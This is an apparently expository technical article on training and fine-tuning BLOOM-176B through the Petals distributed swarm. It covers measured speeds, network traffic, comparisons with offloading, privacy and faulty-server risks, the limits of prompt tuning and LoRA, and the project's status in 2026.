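Borzunov and colleagues timed training on BLOOM-176B with three servers, each with one 80 GB A100, on a simulated 1 Gbit/s network with a delay of under 5 milliseconds. The client trained a prompt and a two-class head on 128-token sequences, using eight processor cores and no GPU. Borzunov and colleagues report these speeds, in tokens per second:

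| Method | Sequences per batch | Prompt tokens | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | 8 | 16 | 195.6 | 57.4 |
| Prompt tuning | 32 | 4 | 293.1 | 84.7 |
| Prompt tuning | 32 | 16 | 272.6 | 82.8 |
| Deep prompt tuning | 8 | 16 | 111.0 | 42.0 |
| Deep prompt tuning | 32 | 4 | 255.8 | 84.8 |
| Deep prompt tuning | 32 | 16 | 164.1 | 64.4 |

For a batch of 32 sequences (4,096 tokens of text), ordinary prompt tuning with 16 prompt tokens took about 15 seconds for the forward pass and 49 for the backward pass, so the client updated the prompt about once a minute. Deep prompt tuning took 89 seconds per batch.

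The backward pass is slow mostly because servers recompute activations, which nearly triples the arithmetic. Small batches are slow because the servers spend much of their time waiting. At 1,024 tokens per piece, eight sequences with their prompts make only two pieces, one with seven sequences and one with the eighth. Thirty-two sequences make five pieces, which different servers can process at the same time.

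The slowness of deep prompts would be easier to explain if the client sent a separate copy of them for every sequence in the batch. Borzunov and colleagues attribute it to the extra parameters, but one copy of those 16 million parameters is only 32 MB, which takes a quarter of a second to send at 1 Gbit/s, and the forward pass took ten seconds longer. Sending thirty-two copies would take about 8 seconds. With four prompt tokens, the same calculation gives 2 seconds, which matches the measured difference.

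On a client without a GPU, training the model to predict words was 5 to 10 times slower than training it to classify text. A two-class head multiplies each vector by a 2 × 14,336 matrix, but predicting the next word requires a score for each of BLOOM's 250,880 vocabulary entries. For this step, the client does about 125,000 times as much arithmetic, or 3.6 billion multiplications per token. With a GPU on the client, the speed was within 10% of the classification figures. Anyone training the personality chatbot on BLOOM-176B therefore needed a GPU of their own, but one with enough memory for the embeddings was enough.

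To get a sense of what these speeds mean for a whole training run, take SST-2, the film-review dataset in the developers' notebook. Its 67,349 training sentences, padded to 64 tokens, come to 4.3 million tokens. One epoch of ordinary prompt tuning at the rates for 32 sequences and 16 prompt tokens would take:

4,310,336 / 272.6 + 4,310,336 / 82.8 ≈ 67,900 seconds, or about 19 hours

Three epochs would take more than two days. This is only an illustration, because the developers measured the rates on longer sequences and their notebook uses smaller models by default.

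### Network traffic

Each token's vector has 14,336 numbers, so at two bytes per number, a batch of 4,096 tokens takes up 117 MB. The client has to transfer that amount twice per server in the forward pass and three times per server in the backward pass, when it sends the activations again along with the gradients. With three servers, that makes 15 transfers, or about 1.8 GB, per training step. An SST-2 epoch would move almost 1.9 TB, not counting the prompt positions.

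On the 25 Mbit/s connection that the developers recommended for generating text, the nine uploads alone would take more than five minutes per step. On faster connections, much of the data can travel while servers compute other parts of the batch. Cutting the bandwidth from 1 Gbit/s to 100 Mbit/s slowed forward passes on 64 sequences by only 28% with three A100 servers, but by 63% with twelve smaller virtual servers, because each extra server adds another full set of transfers.

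Release 1.1.5 roughly halved fine-tuning traffic by sending numbers in the 16-bit bfloat16 format by default. According to the Petals release notes, it also replaced random routes with routes chosen to maximize throughput, which the developers expected to fix the timeouts early users had run into. Release 2.1.0 made clients prioritize servers with longer runs of blocks, which reduces the number of transfers.

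A swarm can train only as fast as its slowest group of blocks, so the volunteers' servers need to be distributed sensibly across the model. Borzunov and colleagues tested their method for this in a simulation with 206 servers that joined and left on a daily cycle, and throughput mostly stayed within 10–15% of the best possible. When servers picked blocks at random, some blocks usually had no server, so the swarm could not run the model.

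### Was it ten times faster than offloading?

The Petals package page, *Run large language models at home, BitTorrent-style*, advertises "Fine-tuning and inference up to 10x faster than offloading". The claim is about right for generation. Petals produced 1.71 tokens per second on the three A100s, while its developers calculated a maximum of 0.18 for offloading on one GPU.

For training, they compared only forward passes. These are the speeds for BLOOM-176B, in tokens per second for each client:

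| Setup | One 128-token sequence | 64 sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Petals, three A100s, 1 Gbit/s | 70.0 | 253.6 |
| Petals, three A100s, 100 Mbit/s | 56.4 | 182.0 |
| Petals, three A100s, 100 Mbit/s, 100 ms delay | 19.7 | 112.2 |
| Offloading, one A100 | 2.5 | 152.4 |
| Petals, ten RTX 3090s, ten clients, 1 Gbit/s | 31.0 | 131.0 |
| Petals, ten RTX 3090s, ten clients, 100 Mbit/s | 20.1 | 28.1 |
| Offloading, one RTX 3090 | 2.2 | 109.3 |

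Petals was 28 times as fast as offloading for one sequence but only 1.7 times as fast for 64. Offloading took 51 seconds for one sequence and 54 seconds for 64, because it spent most of the time moving weights. If a batch of 32 also took about 53 seconds, offloading would run at 77 tokens per second, compared with 272.6 for prompt tuning through Petals. For a typical training batch, Petals was therefore probably three or four times as fast on a good network.

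Petals could be slower than offloading on a poor network, as it was for 64 sequences with 100 ms of delay. Ten people sharing ten gaming cards each got a higher speed at 1 Gbit/s than they would have alone, but at 100 Mbit/s each got about a quarter of the speed of offloading. Petals also had less of an advantage with a smaller model. With Llama 2 (70B) on three T4 cards, it processed 64 sequences at 155.1 tokens per second, compared with 139.9 for offloading.

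The A100 comparison also uses three GPUs for Petals but one for offloading. In their 2022 paper, Borzunov and colleagues calculated that offloading on three A100s could process 64 sequences at 325.1 tokens per second, which is faster than Petals. They calculated a speed of 226.3 tokens per second if two GPUs had to share a connection to main memory.

The paper's best-case offloading figures for a single sequence look too low. Each equals the figure for 64 sequences divided by 64, as if one sequence took as long to compute as 64. The paper's minimum time for moving the weights is 5.5 seconds, which would allow up to 23 tokens per second for a 128-token sequence, but the paper lists 2.7. Well-tuned offloading might therefore have reduced the 28-fold gap to about threefold.

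The Petals project didn't publish a comparison of Petals and offloading on backward passes, which take up most of the training time. Offloading has to move the weights a second time for the backward pass, but Petals servers do extra recomputation, so the forward-pass results don't show which was faster overall.

### Curious and faulty servers

A server that hosts BLOOM's first block receives vectors straight from the embedding table, which anyone can download. The server's owner can therefore match each vector to its token and read the text. The soft prompt arrives with the text, so the owner could copy that too. Borzunov and colleagues advise people with sensitive data to use only servers they trust or to set up a private swarm. Petals 1.1.3 let clients list the servers they would use, and 2.1.0 let them block particular ones.

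The developers hoped that special hardware or secure multi-party computation, in which machines compute on data they can't read, would eventually solve the privacy problem. Some newer systems still lack hardware protection. *OpenTela* (Yao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that runs models for more than 1,000 researchers. Users can restrict their requests to trusted providers, but a provider can still secretly record prompts.

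Training labels are also at risk, even though the client never sends them. In *Label Privacy in Split Learning for Large Models with Parameter-Efficient Training* (2024), Zmushko, Mansurov and colleagues, including Petals developer Ryabinin, studied fine-tuning services that, like Petals, run individual forward and backward passes for a client. They trained a smaller model, DeBERTa-v2-XXL, on SST-2 and plotted the gradients the client sent to the server. The gradients fell into two groups, one for each label, so simple clustering would show which sentences had the same label. The server would then only have to work out which group was positive. The activations also separated into groups as training went on.

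Their defence relies on the same property that makes loss scaling work in Petals. For fixed inputs and weights, the backward pass is linear in the gradient that the client sends. If g is that gradient, z is random noise and J is the matrix of derivatives of the server's outputs with respect to the trained values, then:

Jᵀg = ½Jᵀ(g + z) + ½Jᵀ(g − z)

To hide a gradient g, the client can send g + z to one server and g − z to another, where z is noise, then average the results. If the noise is large and the servers don't share what they receive, neither can recover much of g. A Petals client could do this without any change to the servers, but it would double their backward computation. The noise also couldn't be too large, because bfloat16 rounds numbers by up to 0.4%. With noise a hundred times larger than the gradient, rounding errors could reach 40% of the gradient's size.

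Zmushko and colleagues needed further measures to protect the activations and to stop a server from inferring gradients from successive versions of the trained parameters. In tests with LoRA on models of up to 7 billion parameters, their full method lost less accuracy than earlier private methods. It protects only the labels, so in Petals the first server could still read the text.

A faulty or malicious server could also return wrong gradients, which would push the prompt in the wrong direction. A user might notice nonsense in a chatbot's reply, but may not discover bad gradients until validation accuracy drops.

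The developers proposed in the 2022 paper that servers deposit points as a pledge and publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of each input and output. Anyone who proved an output wrong could claim the pledge. In the 2023 paper, they proposed validators that would send servers disguised test requests and ban any server that failed. Clients could also run the same data through two separate chains and compare the results, which would at least double the computation needed for training.

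The points system was still in development in July 2023, according to the Petals FAQ, and the highlights of later releases don't mention it or the validators. *Trust-Aware Routing for Distributed Generative AI Inference at the Edge* (2026) lists Petals' trust model as "best-effort", which assumes that participants cooperate.

### What a prompt or adapter can learn

A fast, honest swarm would still leave the question of whether a few trained vectors can teach a model enough. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, proved that soft prompts and prefix tuning can express less than full fine-tuning, even with the same number of trainable parameters. The reason lies in how attention works. Suppose there is one prefix token, p, and token i gives token j the score sᵢⱼ. The share of i's attention that goes to j is:

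aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢₚ) + Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ))

For two text tokens j and l, the ratio aᵢⱼ/aᵢₗ is exp(sᵢⱼ − sᵢₗ), which doesn't depend on the prefix. The prefix can't make token i attend more to j relative to l. It can only reduce attention to the text as a whole and add a bias to the attention layer's output.

This limit applies to both kinds of prompt in Petals, but only within a single attention layer with given inputs. A prefix changes the vectors that the first block produces, so the attention pattern in later blocks can change. An adapter between blocks avoids the limit more directly, because it can change the text's vectors before the next block computes its attention scores.

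Other researchers found similar limits in simple settings. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that a one-layer transformer with fixed weights can't learn certain pairs of examples from a prompt, however long the prompt is. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), researchers trained a model to predict flips of coins with every possible bias, then tried to adapt it to just two kinds of coin. Soft prompts improved its predictions but couldn't make them optimal, while training the weights gave more flexibility.

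None of this rules out good results on SST-2. A large language model can already tell praise from criticism, and the prompt only has to bring that ability out. The prompt is also large relative to the training labels, with 229,376 parameters for 67,349 labels that carry at most one bit each. The proofs give more reason to doubt that prompt tuning would work on a task the model can't already do.

The evidence for LoRA is more encouraging. In *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025), John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines compared it with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. They report that LoRA learned just as well from small and medium-sized datasets, but fell behind when a dataset was too large for the adapter's capacity. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, even rank-1 matrices matched full fine-tuning.

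LoRA worked best when it covered the feed-forward layers. Applying it only to attention gave worse results, even with the same number of parameters. Attention and feed-forward layers are both inside the blocks, where a Petals client had no standard way to train anything. The results are therefore weak evidence about soft prompts, or about a single adapter between two blocks.

Training through Petals also lost the compute saving that LoRA normally brings. According to Hugging Face's guide *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA takes about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning, as expected from skipping the gradients for frozen weights, which are about a third of the work. If a forward pass is one unit, full fine-tuning takes three and LoRA takes two. Training a soft prompt in Petals takes nearly four because of the recomputation on the servers.

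### Petals in 2026

The Petals code last changed on 7 September 2024, according to the October 2026 record in Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*. The newest main release is 2.2.0, from 2023, and the Python package had about 300 downloads in a month. These records don't show whether volunteers still run the public swarm, so a private one is the safer choice for training through Petals.

Researchers still use the Petals code for experiments. *Serving Chain-structured Jobs with Large Memory Footprints* (2026) modifies it to test new ways of arranging servers, running a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on nine emulated machines. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) uses Petals as a baseline for BloomBee, a new system with up to 1.76 times the throughput of its competitors. Both papers are about generating text.

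People can now fine-tune a model too large for their own hardware through a hosted service such as Tinker, which Kellogg (2025), in *ThinkyMachines*, describes as Thinking Machines' interface for training LoRA adapters. To run a model on pooled computers, they can use Mesh LLM, which splits layers across machines over the internet and has a public network. However, a commenter in *mesh llm distributed ai computing on iroh* points out that Mesh LLM has no protection against malicious hosts.
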